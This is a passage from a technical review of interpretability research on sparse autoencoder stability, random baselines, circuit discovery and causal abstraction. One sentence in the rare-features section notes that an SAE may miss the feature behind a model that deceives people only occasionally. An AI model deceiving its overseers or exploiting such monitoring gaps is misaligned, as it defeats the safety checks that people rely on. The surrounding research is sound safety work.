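Matched latents may also differ in their effects on the output, because these scores compare only their directions. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) tests whether ablating a latent changes the output in the same way as ablating its match in another SAE. In DINOv2, an image model, the share of pairs that passed rose from layer 6 to layer 11, so how well latents carry over between seeds depends partly on the layer.

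### The same region, divided differently

When a latent fails to reappear, the new SAE may have missed something, or it may have described the same activations using other directions. Gerasimov and colleagues found evidence for the second explanation. They used the main directions of variation among one SAE's unstable latents to approximate the unstable latents in another. The approximation was nearly as good as one based on the second SAE's own latents, so the unstable latents in both SAEs covered the same region of activation space.

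An experiment on artificial data shows how this can happen. It used 100 features in a 32-dimensional space, with 80 pointing in unrelated directions and 20 crowded into a single plane. SAEs recovered the 80 in nearly every run, but latents for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Many different sets of a few well-spread directions can build any point in a plane, so training settles on a different set each time.

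In such cases, the reproducible unit would be a subspace rather than a direction. But the subspaces in GPT-2 were large. Measured by effective rank, the unstable latents occupied about 60 per cent of the layer's 768 dimensions, compared with about 80 per cent for the stable ones. We learn little about how to divide several hundred dimensions into units from knowing that they recur as a block. Gerasimov and colleagues also acknowledge that shared subspaces may not explain every unstable latent.

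Removing unstable latents harmed the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones. This was true even though the researchers removed four times as many unstable latents, to allow for their firing less than half as often. Automatic descriptions of unstable latents mentioned substrings 39 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent for stable ones, so many unstable latents seem to detect fragments of spelling.

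This suggests keeping only the latents that recur. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled latents from several SAEs, selected the most reproducible and briefly trained a new SAE that started from them. It was nearly as accurate as an ordinary TopK SAE and much more stable. The method requires training several SAEs to build one, and it drops the rare latents that a safety researcher might want.

### Making the code identifiable

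Two SAEs with the same directions can still explain an input using different latents, as Nelson and colleagues proved. They therefore call an SAE identifiable only if independent training runs give nearly the same dictionary and nearly the same active latents on each input, apart from reordering and changes of sign. They tried to meet this definition by making three changes to a TopK SAE:

- They allowed latents to have negative strengths. An ordinary SAE needs two latents for a direction and its opposite.
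- They added a penalty for overlap among directions that could plausibly be active together.
- They replaced the one-step encoder with the five-step encoder described in the previous section.

The table adds these changes one at a time. "Direction" is the average similarity of matched directions. "Active set" is the number of latents active in both SAEs divided by the number active in either, averaged over inputs.

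| SAE | Artificial data: direction | Artificial data: active set | Pythia-160M: direction | Pythia-160M: active set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.61 | 0.11 | 0.81 | 0.40 |
| With negative strengths | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.87 | 0.63 |
| With overlap penalty as well | 0.93 | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| With five-step encoder as well | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.38 |

On the artificial data, where each activation was a sparse sum of fixed directions, the complete method was almost perfectly identifiable. On Pythia, it reconstructed the activations best but was slightly less identifiable than an ordinary TopK SAE. Allowing negative strengths was the only change that clearly improved identifiability. Even with that change, two SAEs shared only about 31 of the 40 latents each used for an input, compared with about 23 for ordinary TopK.

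Nelson and colleagues blame the difficulty of training the five-step encoder. Another possibility is that Pythia's activations are not sparse sums of fixed directions, in which case better training would not produce a unique answer. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

### Larger dictionaries

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) asked what happens when the dictionary grows. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete (nothing is missing) and atomic (no unit divides into smaller ones). They tested completeness with a method called stitching, using eight SAEs for the same layer of GPT-2, each with between 768 and 98,304 latents.

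Stitching takes a latent from a larger SAE and adds its contribution to a smaller SAE's reconstruction. If the error falls, the latent supplies information that the smaller SAE lacked, and it is called a novel latent. If the error rises, the smaller SAE already represented that information, and the combined reconstruction counts it twice. Such a latent is called a reconstruction latent, and it can improve the smaller SAE only if it replaces the related latents already there.

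Testing every combination would take too long, so Leask and colleagues instead classed a latent as novel if its similarity to every latent in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7. By this rule, 657 of the 1,536 latents in one SAE were novel compared with the SAE half its size. One of them responded to the phrase "make sure", and its similarity to the nearest latents in the smaller dictionary was only about 0.3.

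The researchers moved in steps from a dictionary of 768 latents to one of 12,288, adding novel latents and then swapping in reconstruction latents. The error fell on average at each stage, so the smaller dictionaries were incomplete. The larger ones may have been too, because going from 49,152 to 98,304 latents still reduced the error by about 6 per cent.

A change of seed is unlikely to explain most of the novel latents here, because Leask and colleagues trained their GPT-2 dictionaries with a sparsity penalty, and small dictionaries trained this way agree well across seeds. Seed would be a more serious problem if the experiment were repeated with large TopK SAEs, since many latents in a TopK SAE have no close match even in an SAE of the same size trained from a different seed.

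### Taking "Einstein" apart

Some latents in the larger SAEs each resembled several latents in a smaller one and seemed to combine them, as a single latent for "blue square" would combine separate latents for "blue" and "square". A sparsity penalty encourages such combinations.

Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second SAE, a meta-SAE, on the first one's dictionary. It takes each of the first SAE's 49,152 decoder directions as input and rebuilds it from about four of its own 2,304 directions, called meta-latents. A latent for Albert Einstein split into meta-latents for science, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. One for rugby split into sports, sports leagues, Ireland and words starting with R.

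Given only descriptions of the meta-latents that make up a latent, a language model picked the right latent from five options 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent by chance. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size. Replacing them with the closest of those latents made the meta-SAE only slightly less accurate.

Leask and colleagues conclude that latents in large dictionaries are often not atomic. There is good evidence that the latents' directions overlap systematically, but weaker evidence that they are nothing more than combinations. The meta-SAE explained only 55 per cent of the variance in the decoder directions. Some of the rest could be a part unique to Einstein, which the network might need to retrieve facts about him that don't apply to other German scientists. The test was also purely geometric. Nobody removed the "German" part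 and checked whether the model lost Einstein's nationality but could still produce other facts about him.

There is no better reason to treat the meta-latents as atomic, because they come from another SAE that is also trained to produce sparse descriptions. Some of the spelling parts, such as the one for words starting with a capital E, may result from absorption.

The researchers are unsure whether canonical units exist, and advise trying several dictionary sizes and choosing whichever suits the task. That is reasonable advice for building a classifier, but anyone counting a network's units this way would get a number that depends on the dictionary's size. A method whose number of units stopped increasing as its capacity grew would avoid this problem, which is part of the appeal of dividing up the weights instead.

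### Dictionaries for random networks

Comparing SAEs across seeds and sizes tests whether they agree with one another, but testing whether they find anything that training put into the network requires a baseline. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. Some copies were the models before training. In others, they replaced each weight matrix with random numbers that had the same mean and variance, and either replaced the embeddings (the vectors that represent input tokens) too or kept them. As a control, they fed a trained model fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding.

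A language model scored interpretability in two steps. It wrote a description of each latent from examples of text that activated the latent, then used the description to judge whether highlighted tokens in other examples activated it. For Pythia-6.9B, the scores for the trained and random networks overlapped, while those for the noise control were near chance. Reconstruction measures were also similar for the trained and random networks. The gap in interpretability was wider in small models, which agrees with an earlier finding by Bricken and colleagues that interpretability scores separated trained from random one-layer transformers.

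The text probably explains much of this. Any given word is absent from most passages, so the embeddings may already be a sparse mixture of directions. If an activation is x = Dz, where z is sparse, then multiplying it by a random matrix W gives WDz, a mixture of new directions with the same sparse coefficients z. An SAE can recover that structure even though the network has learned nothing. Heap and colleagues also found signs in small simulations that random networks make their inputs sparser, but they left open which effect matters more.

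Heap and colleagues did find a difference between trained and random models on another measure, how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. In trained models, the spread increased in later layers, as one would expect if latents there represented more abstract things. In random models it stayed low, so a typical latent responded to only one or a few tokens.

Stability across seeds also distinguishes trained networks from random ones. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable latents fell sharply, although many latents still had high interpretability scores. Evidence that a latent reflects training should therefore include its recurrence across seeds as well as a plausible label.

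### Dictionaries with random parts

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained network and randomised part of the SAE instead. In one version, they fixed the decoder's directions at random values and trained everything else. In another, they fixed the encoder's directions, so each latent responded to a random pattern above a learned threshold. A "soft-frozen" version trained the decoder's directions but kept their similarity to their random starting values at or above 0.8.

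The table shows results for one layer of Gemma-2-2B, with 73,728 latents and about 160 active at once. Probing measures how accurately a simple classifier can recognise a concept, such as a person's profession, from the best one or five latents, where guessing would score 0.50. Causal editing swaps latent values to try to change one fact, such as which country Paris is in, without changing others, such as the language spoken there.

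| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

Interpretability scores were also close, at 0.90 for the fully trained SAE and 0.88 for the soft-frozen one. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the baselines match trained SAEs, so good scores don't prove that an SAE has found meaningful features.

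No baseline equals the trained SAE on every measure, and the best baseline differs between measures, so "match" is too strong. Across all models and layers tested, the trained SAE was significantly better in 30 of 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing with one latent and 20 of 30 for causal editing. The gap in explained variance was large for the two fully frozen versions, and the gap in probing was usually wider with five latents than with one.

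The soft-frozen version is also less random than it sounds. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its random starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to a real feature at right angles to that starting point. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, two random directions would almost never have a similarity above 0.1, so the 0.8 limit allows a lot of learning. Korznikov and colleagues partly addressed this by tightening the limit to 0.95. Explained variance fell to 0.69, but the probing and causal editing scores fell only to 0.64 and 0.68.

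Interpretability scores depend on when a latent fires. The encoder determines this, and both decoder baselines have trained encoders, so the frozen encoder is the fairer comparison. About 30 per cent of its latents scored above 0.7. The trained SAE did much better, with an average score of 0.90, but the frozen encoder's result still shows that a handful of well-labelled latents proves little.

The results do expose a weakness in the causal-editing score. It averages how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same, so an edit that did nothing would score about 0.5. In a layer of Llama-3-8B, one baseline failed to train and explained none of the variance but scored 0.49. The fully trained SAE of the same type scored 0.53, so the score is almost useless for judging SAE quality at that layer.

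Korznikov and colleagues also found that one SAE reached most of its final accuracy after 5 per cent of its training, while most of its decoder directions were still close to their random starting values. This may help explain the disagreement between seeds. If an SAE can do well by slightly adjusting whatever directions it starts with, different starting points will lead to different dictionaries.

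### Could the features still be there?

These results support the conclusions that SAE latents are not unique and that common scores are poor evidence that an SAE has found what the network uses. They do not establish that networks have no features. Heap et al. and Korznikov et al. both present their results as criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as proof that SAEs find nothing.

The stronger conclusion doesn't follow, because dictionaries can disagree even when each has captured features that exist in the data. Song and colleagues trained SAEs with 160 latents on artificial data built from 80 known features. The learned dictionaries had an average similarity of 0.95 to the true features, but only 0.77 to each other. With twice as many latents as features, several latents could represent the same feature about equally well, and different runs learned different ones.

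SAEs can also miss features that exist. Korznikov and colleagues built data from 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, and gave the SAEs the correct dictionary size and sparsity. When all the features were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9 per cent of them. A BatchTopK SAE, which limits the number of active features across a whole batch of inputs instead of for each input, recovered three of the 3,200 while explaining about two thirds of the variance.

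These experiments can't show that real networks have a definite set of features, because the researchers built the features in. Interventions on the network are better evidence. For example, Chanin and colleagues ablated the latent for "short", and their results suggest that the model used the "starts with S" direction however the dictionary had divided it up. But they could run that test only because they already knew which feature to look for.

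Rare features are the hardest to find without such knowledge. When Korznikov and colleagues made some features much more common than others, as they are in language, TopK recovered 43 per cent of the features and the other three types of SAE only 7 to 9 per cent, almost all of them among the most common. This is a problem for anyone hoping to guarantee a model's safety by listing all its features. If a model deceives people only occasionally, an SAE may miss the relevant feature, and high explained variance would not rule this out.

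## Is the circuit for a task a distinct part of the network?

Researchers who study circuits start from one behaviour, such as completing a certain kind of sentence, and look for the subgraph responsible for it. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, also require this subgraph to be minimal. This criterion gives one unit per task, so it is informative only if different tasks have different circuits.

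### How researchers find a circuit

A computational graph has a node for each operation in a network and an edge wherever the output of one operation feeds into another. For a transformer, the nodes are usually attention heads and MLP blocks. Because the residual stream connects them, each component has an edge to nearly every later one. A circuit is a subset of these nodes and edges.

The best-known example is *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied how GPT-2 Small, a model with 144 attention heads, identifies indirect objects. Given a sentence such as "When Anna and Tom left the shop, Tom handed the keys to", the model should predict "Anna". The researchers measured success by the logit difference, the model's raw score for the right name minus its score for the wrong one. The difference averaged 3.56, and the right name scored higher in 99.3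 per cent of sentences.

The search for a circuit usually goes as follows:

1. Pair each clean input with a corrupted one that differs only in what matters for the task. Wang and colleagues replaced the names with three unrelated ones, so that no name was the right answer.
2. Run the model on both inputs and record the activations.
3. Run the model on the clean input again, but replace one component's output with its value from the corrupted run. This is called patching. If the logit difference falls sharply, the component carries information that the task requires.
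4. Repeat this for every component and keep those whose effect exceeds a cut-off.

Wang and colleagues patched each head's output only along chosen paths through the network, which let them work backwards from the prediction. They first found three "name mover" heads that copy the right name to the output, then looked for the heads that influence the name movers, and so on. The final circuit had 26 heads in seven groups. Some heads detect that "Tom" occurs twice, and others use this to steer the name movers away from "Tom", so that they copy the other name.

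The researchers did not search the MLP blocks, but the model can't do the task without the MLP blocks that come after the first one. The 26 heads are therefore not the whole mechanism.

Patching requires a separate run for each component, which is too slow for a model with hundreds of thousands of neurons. Newer methods estimate all the effects at once, much as Han and colleagues did for neurons. In the formula, the gradient is the rate at which the output score L changes with an activation a:

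estimated effect = (corrupted a − clean a) × gradient of L

This estimate can be badly wrong. Suppose L equals a up to a = 1 and stays at 1 after that, and that a is 3 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted one. Patching lowers L from 1 to 0, but the gradient at a = 3 is zero, so the estimated effect is zero. EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients) averages the gradient over several points between the two inputs. With five points, at a = 0, 0.6, 1.2, 1.8 and 2.4, the average gradient is 0.4 and the estimate is −1.2, much closer to the true effect of −1. Relevance patching (RelP) instead computes a single gradient after replacing the network's nonlinear steps with linear approximations.

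### Sufficiency, necessity and minimality

A circuit is sufficient if the network can still do the task after researchers ablate everything else. It is necessary if ablating the circuit removes the ability, and minimal if every part of it is needed for the task. Wang and colleagues' circuit was close to sufficient, since it kept 87 per cent of the logit difference.

A network can have more than one circuit that is sufficient for a task. Wang and colleagues imagine a network with two identical circuits, either of which can produce the answer. Neither is necessary, so a researcher who finds one may never notice the other. To catch such cases, they added a completeness test, which requires the circuit and the whole model to perform about equally well after the same heads are removed from both. In the example, removing all the heads in the known circuit leaves nothing of that circuit, but the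 model still gives the right answer, so the circuit fails the test.

A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, too many to test. Random subsets revealed no serious problem, but a targeted search found subsets whose removal left a gap of up to 3.09 between the circuit and the model, or 87 per cent of the original logit difference. A smaller circuit with only the main groups of heads was about as sufficient as the full one, so the researchers could not have chosen between them by sufficiency alone. The smaller circuit was also about as incomplete in the worst cases, but it did worse when the researchers removed random subsets. Researchers have counted every sufficient circuit in some tiny networks, but nobody can do this for a language model.

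In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) turned these requirements into statistical tests and applied them to six published circuits. Two came from Tracr, a tool that compiles a short program into a transformer's weights, so the true circuit is known. The other four were circuits for identifying indirect objects, continuing a repeated sequence ("induction"), predicting variable names in code documentation ("docstring"), and predicting that an event ended in a later year than it began ("greater-than").

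| Circuit | Performs as well as the model | Nothing relevant remains without it | No unnecessary edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled programs | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect object | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The indirect-object and greater-than circuits, which failed every test, were the only ones from GPT-2 Small. The induction and docstring circuits came from much smaller transformers. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20 per cent of the edges from the indirect-object circuit, and about half from the greater-than circuit, with little effect on how well each matched the model. A pass means only that the test detected no problem, and the researchers did not measure how often the first two tests miss problems.

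The circuits are still far from arbitrary. The indirect-object and greater-than circuits matched the model better than most random circuits, even when the random ones contained 90 per cent of the model's edges. Ablating any of the four circuits from trained networks also did more damage than ablating a random circuit of the same size from the rest of the network.

### Backup heads

When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent, because other heads began copying the name instead. They added eight of these "backup name movers" to the circuit, although the backups do not normally move the name to the output. Whether the backups belong there depends on whether a circuit should describe what the network does or what it could do after damage.

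McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found the same kind of compensation in a model with 7 billion parameters. They ablated one layer at a time while the model completed factual statements. When they ablated a layer in the middle of the network, later layers made up for about 70 per cent of the loss. Wang and colleagues had suggested that networks develop backups to cope with dropout, but McGrath and colleagues' model was trained without dropout, so something else must have caused the compensation there.

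Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured this effect, known as self-repair, for single heads on ordinary text. If a head's own output adds 0.5 to the correct token's score, but ablating the head lowers the score by only 0.2, later parts of the network have made up the other 0.3. Many heads in the later layers of several models showed some self-repair. The amount varied greatly from token to token, and the score sometimes rose after the ablation.

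Self-repair can occur without a spare mechanism. Before making its prediction, a transformer rescales the residual stream to a standard size. Ablating a head tends to shrink the stream, so the rescaling amplifies everything that remains. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this could explain about 30 per cent of the self-repair they observed. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39 per cent of the self-repair in the indirect-object circuit to two heads that normally lower the scores of names that other heads have promoted. Ablating the name movers leaves these heads with less to suppress.

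A small ablation effect is weak evidence that a component is unimportant. It is also weak evidence that the network contains a duplicate of that component, unless researchers find out what made up for the loss.

### The circuit depends on the ablation

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) identify six choices that researchers make when they test a circuit by ablation. These include whether to ablate nodes or edges, which value to substitute, and whether to ablate at every position in the text or only at some. Seven earlier studies had each used a different combination.

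Miller and colleagues retested the indirect-object circuit. The original figure of 87 per cent came from ablating whole heads at specific positions by replacing their outputs with averages. When they ablated edges instead, the median score was well over 100 per cent, meaning that the circuit gave the right name a larger lead over the wrong one than the full model did. Ablating edges is arguably the fairer test, because the circuit is supposed to consist of particular connections. Using values from another input instead of averages tended to lower the score, as did ablating at every position. The score also varied widely between sentences, and for a few it reached tens of thousands of per cent. This can happen because the score is the circuit's lead divided by the full model's, which is sometimes close to zero.

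Some of these differences arise because the ablations measure different things. One of the Tracr programs calculates the proportion of characters so far that are the letter x. An edge in its network carries only information about position, which is the same for every input. Setting the edge to zero destroys this information, so the edge counts as part of the circuit by that test, but substituting its value from another input changes nothing, so by that test it doesn't.

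The circuit for identifying indirect objects also depends on the kind of ablation. Zero ablation should reveal the mechanism that makes the model predict a name at all. Replacing activations with their average over similar sentences preserves the information that a name comes next, so it isolates the mechanism that chooses between the names. A task therefore has no definite circuit until researchers specify a baseline for comparison. Once Miller and colleagues used the same kind of ablation to define the true circuit and to search for it, three automatic methods recovered the circuits of both Tracr programs perfectly.

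### Do different tasks have different circuits?

A circuit can be necessary for a task because the network needs it for everything. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested for this in five models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, with 2 to 4 billion parameters. The six tasks were two-digit addition, Boolean logic, identifying indirect objects, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and easy and hard science questions.

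For each of 1,000 examples of a task, they scored every node and kept the top 10 per cent. The task's circuit consisted of the nodes that they had kept for at least half of the examples. They then calculated three quantities:

- *Reuse* is the share of the nodes kept for an example that belong to the task's circuit, averaged over examples.
- *Necessity* is how much more accuracy the model loses when they ablate the circuit than when they ablate a random set of the same size and composition, as a fraction of its normal accuracy.
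- The *specificity gap* is the fall in accuracy from ablating the task's own circuit, minus the average fall from ablating the circuits of the other five tasks. It applies the logic of double dissociation to many tasks at once.

The table gives median reuse and the averages of the other two.

| Nodes | Method | Reuse | Necessity | Specificity gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.56 | 0.7 |
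| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 78.4% | 0.11 | 5.4 |
| MLP neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 0.49 | 29.4 |
| MLP neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 0.50 | 26.8 |

Circuits made of heads and MLP blocks were stable across examples but hardly specific to a task. Circuits made of neurons were much more specific, but they included very little of what the model used on any one example. These results came from setting activations to zero. Substituting average values gave specificity gaps with EAP-IG of 1.6 points for heads and MLP blocks and 36.1 points for neurons, so the difference in specificity doesn't depend on using zeros.

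The coarse circuits in the Gemma models could hardly have differed between tasks. The base model has 234 nodes, made up of 208 heads and 26 MLP blocks. The top 10 per cent contained 24 nodes, and on average at least 20 were MLP blocks, whatever the task. The circuits for addition and science questions were therefore both close to a list of all the MLP blocks. This doesn't explain the whole result, because circuits in the Llama and Qwen models included many more heads and still had gaps of less than 3 points with EAP-IG.

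Li and Subramani found that circuits depended more on the method used to find them than on the task. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of nodes in both divided by the number in either. With attention heads and MLP blocks as nodes, the circuits EAP-IG found for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56, while the circuits EAP-IG and RelP found for the same task had an overlap of 0.23.

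The two methods may disagree partly because they estimated slightly different things. Li and Subramani used RelP to estimate the effect of restoring a clean activation in a corrupted run, while EAP-IG averages over points between the clean and corrupted inputs. If a network has two parallel mechanisms, restoring either one may bring back the right answer, even though removing just one from a clean run changes nothing. But if two reasonable methods select such different nodes, we can't call either list *the* circuit without further evidence.

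Li and Subramani point out that the overlap between tasks may be real. Networks may reuse the same components for many purposes, which could help them generalise. In Llama-3.2-3B, the circuits for all six tasks shared 17 components (14 MLP blocks and three attention heads). One head attends mostly to the start of the text, and the other two attend to the tokens relevant to each task. If these components are general-purpose, they may be worth studying as a unit, but not as the unit for a particular task such as addition or identifying indirect objects.

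Earlier researchers had concluded that two tasks share an algorithm in GPT-2 Medium because 78 per cent of the heads in its indirect-object circuit were also in its circuit for a task about coloured objects. Li and Subramani reply that heads needed for every task would produce the same overlap. When they ablated only the components that were in one task's circuit and not in another's, they usually harmed other tasks at least as much as the intended one. The exception was addition, which lost 95 per cent of its accuracy while the other tasks lost an average of 25 per cent, so addition may have some components of its own.

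### Circuits made of neurons and latents

Heads and MLP blocks may be too large to separate one task from another. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found much finer circuits in Llama 3.1 8B for subject–verb agreement, such as choosing between "is" and "are". They built these circuits from the hidden neurons of MLP blocks, which made them about 100 times smaller than circuits built from the coordinates of the blocks' output, which has no privileged basis. Earlier comparisons that made neurons look like poor building blocks for circuits had used those output coordinates. About 200 hidden neurons selected with RelP were enough to reproduce the behaviour almost perfectly, and ablating them almost eliminated it.

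These circuits were about as small as circuits made of SAE latents, and they don't depend on a dictionary that might change with the seed. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) cites further evidence of sparse computation by neurons in a larger model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B.

Arora and colleagues also traced how a model names the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They found 257 influential neurons, picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions, and sorted these into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Rescaling the activations of five of the groups changed the model's answer in the expected way. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for example, made the model name the capital of a different state. For most of 50 similar questions, adjusting a single neuron made the model answer with the state instead of its capital. These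 results are good evidence that individual neurons can have specific effects, but weaker evidence that the six groups are units, because the researchers chose the groups' members by hand from a much longer list.

These findings seem to conflict with the low reuse of neurons in Li and Subramani's experiments, but the science questions in those experiments vary much more than Arora and colleagues' agreement sentences, which followed a few fixed templates. Li and Subramani also kept far more neurons for each example, about 24,000 in Gemma 2 2B. Many of these probably had little effect, which could have lowered reuse. However, neurons were reused much less than heads and MLP blocks at every cut-off Li and Subramani tried, from 1 to 30 per cent.

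Li and Subramani also tested SAE latents, using Gemma Scope dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B. Average reuse was 17.3 per cent for latents and 9.4 per cent for neurons, compared with at least 91 per cent on every task for heads and MLP blocks. The specificity gap was 28.3 per cent of normal accuracy for latents and 29.7 per cent for neurons. However, the latent circuits were about a tenth the size of the neuron circuits, averaging 226 latents compared with 2,242 neurons.

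The results for indirect objects suggest why fine-grained circuits vary so much between examples. The task's circuit contained 256 latents, but ablating them left the model's accuracy at 100 per cent. Ablating the top latents for each sentence instead made the right name more than 100,000 times less likely. Li and Subramani conclude that the latents shared across sentences represent the template, while the ones that select the name differ from sentence to sentence. The same heads can work for every sentence in GPT-2 Small because a name mover can copy whichever name remains, whereas a latent that represents "Anna" doesn't help when the answer is "Mary". The same behaviour may therefore have one circuit when the nodes are heads and many when they are latents.

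## Does matching an algorithm fix the units?

A circuit shows which parts of a network matter for a behaviour, but not what each part contributes. In causal abstraction, a researcher starts by writing down a simple algorithm for the task, with named intermediate variables, and then looks for parts of the network that could play the role of those variables. By this criterion, a unit is whatever plays the role of one variable.

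### Swapping one variable

To play the role of a variable in the algorithm, a part of the network must respond to interventions as the variable would. The standard test is an interchange intervention, which uses two inputs called the base and the source. The researcher runs the algorithm on the base, but sets one variable to the value it has on the source. The researcher then runs the network on the base, replaces the candidate part's activation with its activation on the source, and checks whether the network's output matches the algorithm's.

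Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate the test with a network that computes AND:

h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂

h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

output = h₁ + h₂ − 1.8

Each input is 1 for true or 0 for false, and a positive output means true. Only the input (1, 1) gives a positive output, 0.08, so the network correctly computes whether both inputs are true. The algorithm stores the first input as V₁ and the second as V₂, and returns true if both are true.

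We can test the guess that h₁ plays the role of V₁ by taking (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source. In the algorithm, V₁ changes from false to true while V₂ stays true, so the output becomes true. In the network, h₁ becomes 0.60 while h₂ stays at 0.94, so the output is −0.26, which means false. The guess is wrong because the two outputs differ.

The two neurons mix the inputs, because the weights rotate them by 20 degrees. Rotating the activations back gives two new coordinates:

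y₁ = 0.94h₁ + 0.34h₂

y₂ = 0.94h₂ − 0.34h₁

These equal x₁ and x₂. If we swap y₁ instead of h₁ and convert back to neurons, the output is 0.08, as the algorithm predicts. The network's version of V₁ is therefore a direction and not a neuron.

Interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps for which the network's output matches the algorithm's, can be high even for the wrong units. The AND network has 16 pairs of base and source. The rotated coordinates match on all 16, but the neurons still match on 15, or 94 per cent. Even a network that always answered "false" would score 75 per cent, because most swaps should produce "false".

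A perfect score doesn't determine the direction exactly either. The correct direction for V₁ is 20 degrees from the first neuron's axis, but any direction between about 14 and 23 degrees passes all 16 tests. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the more general point that agreement between a network and an algorithm under corresponding interventions doesn't by itself show where the network represents each variable.

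### Distributed alignment search

In a larger network, nobody can guess the right rotation. Geiger and colleagues' method, distributed alignment search, learns it:

1. Choose an algorithm, a layer, and the number of dimensions for each variable.
2. Rotate the layer's activations on the base and the source.
3. Replace the base's values in one variable's coordinates with the source's values, rotate back, and let the network finish its computation.
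4. Adjust the rotation by gradient descent so that the output moves closer to the one the algorithm gives after the same swap.

The network's weights stay fixed during the search. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) explains that the leftover coordinates form an extra subspace, which is supposed to be irrelevant to the algorithm. A later version of the method, described in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), also learns how many dimensions each variable needs. Saha and colleagues fitted rotations to two functions to make the answers readable, whereas this search optimizes directly for the right effect on the output.

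Geiger and colleagues tested the method on a small network that received two pairs of objects and had to judge whether the pairs were both matched or both mismatched. The natural algorithm checks each pair and then compares the results. In the first layer, the best rotation had an interchange accuracy of 100 per cent, compared with at most 73 per cent for groups of neurons and 50 per cent by chance. An algorithm that stored the first object scored close to chance.

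They also checked whether the units they found could be divided further. The variable for "the first pair matches" could not be split to reveal the identity of the first object. In BERT, a language model they trained to judge whether one sentence implies another, a 256-dimensional subspace perfectly matched a variable for whether one word implies another, as "dog" implies "mammal". But a second rotation divided this subspace into parts for the two words, with an accuracy of up to 98 per cent, so the model was storing the two words rather than their relation. The subspace is one unit according to the first algorithm and two according to the second, although both algorithms pass the test.

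### Counting every explanation

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked how many explanations of a network satisfy the usual criteria. They used networks small enough to search exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true.

They first found 85 circuits that each computed XOR perfectly on its own. They then tried to interpret the neurons in each circuit as logic gates. An interpretation was consistent if every neuron's activations matched the output of its gate, given the interpretations of the neurons feeding into it. The circuits averaged 535.8 consistent interpretations each, or 45,543 in total.

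Starting from algorithms did not give a unique answer either. The researchers took two ways of building XOR from simpler gates and tried to match the gates to groups of neurons. They found 159 mappings with perfect interchange accuracy, after excluding those contained in another mapping. Both algorithms had perfect mappings, so the test did not determine which algorithm the network used or where its variables were.

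Some of these explanations hardly differ. For one circuit in a second XOR network, Méloux and colleagues list two interpretations that agree on four of the five neurons. In one, the last neuron computes "not A", and in the other it computes "B and not A", where A and B are the values of the two neurons before it. These differ only when A and B are both false, which no input causes. Other disagreements are more substantial. In the same circuit, one neuron can be interpreted as "not both inputs" or "neither input", depending on where we draw the line between high and low activations. A neuron that counted the true inputs would allow both interpretations, so some of the ambiguity may come from requiring variables to be either true or false.

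As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect minimal mappings from 8 to 3,700. These medians exclude networks for which the search found nothing. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one minimal mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. The circuit figures are underestimates because the researchers considered only circuits that left out more than 30 per cent of the network.

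Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations for each gate, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. The reduction was statistically significant up to four gates, but not beyond. This gives some reason to hope that networks trained on more tasks are less ambiguous.

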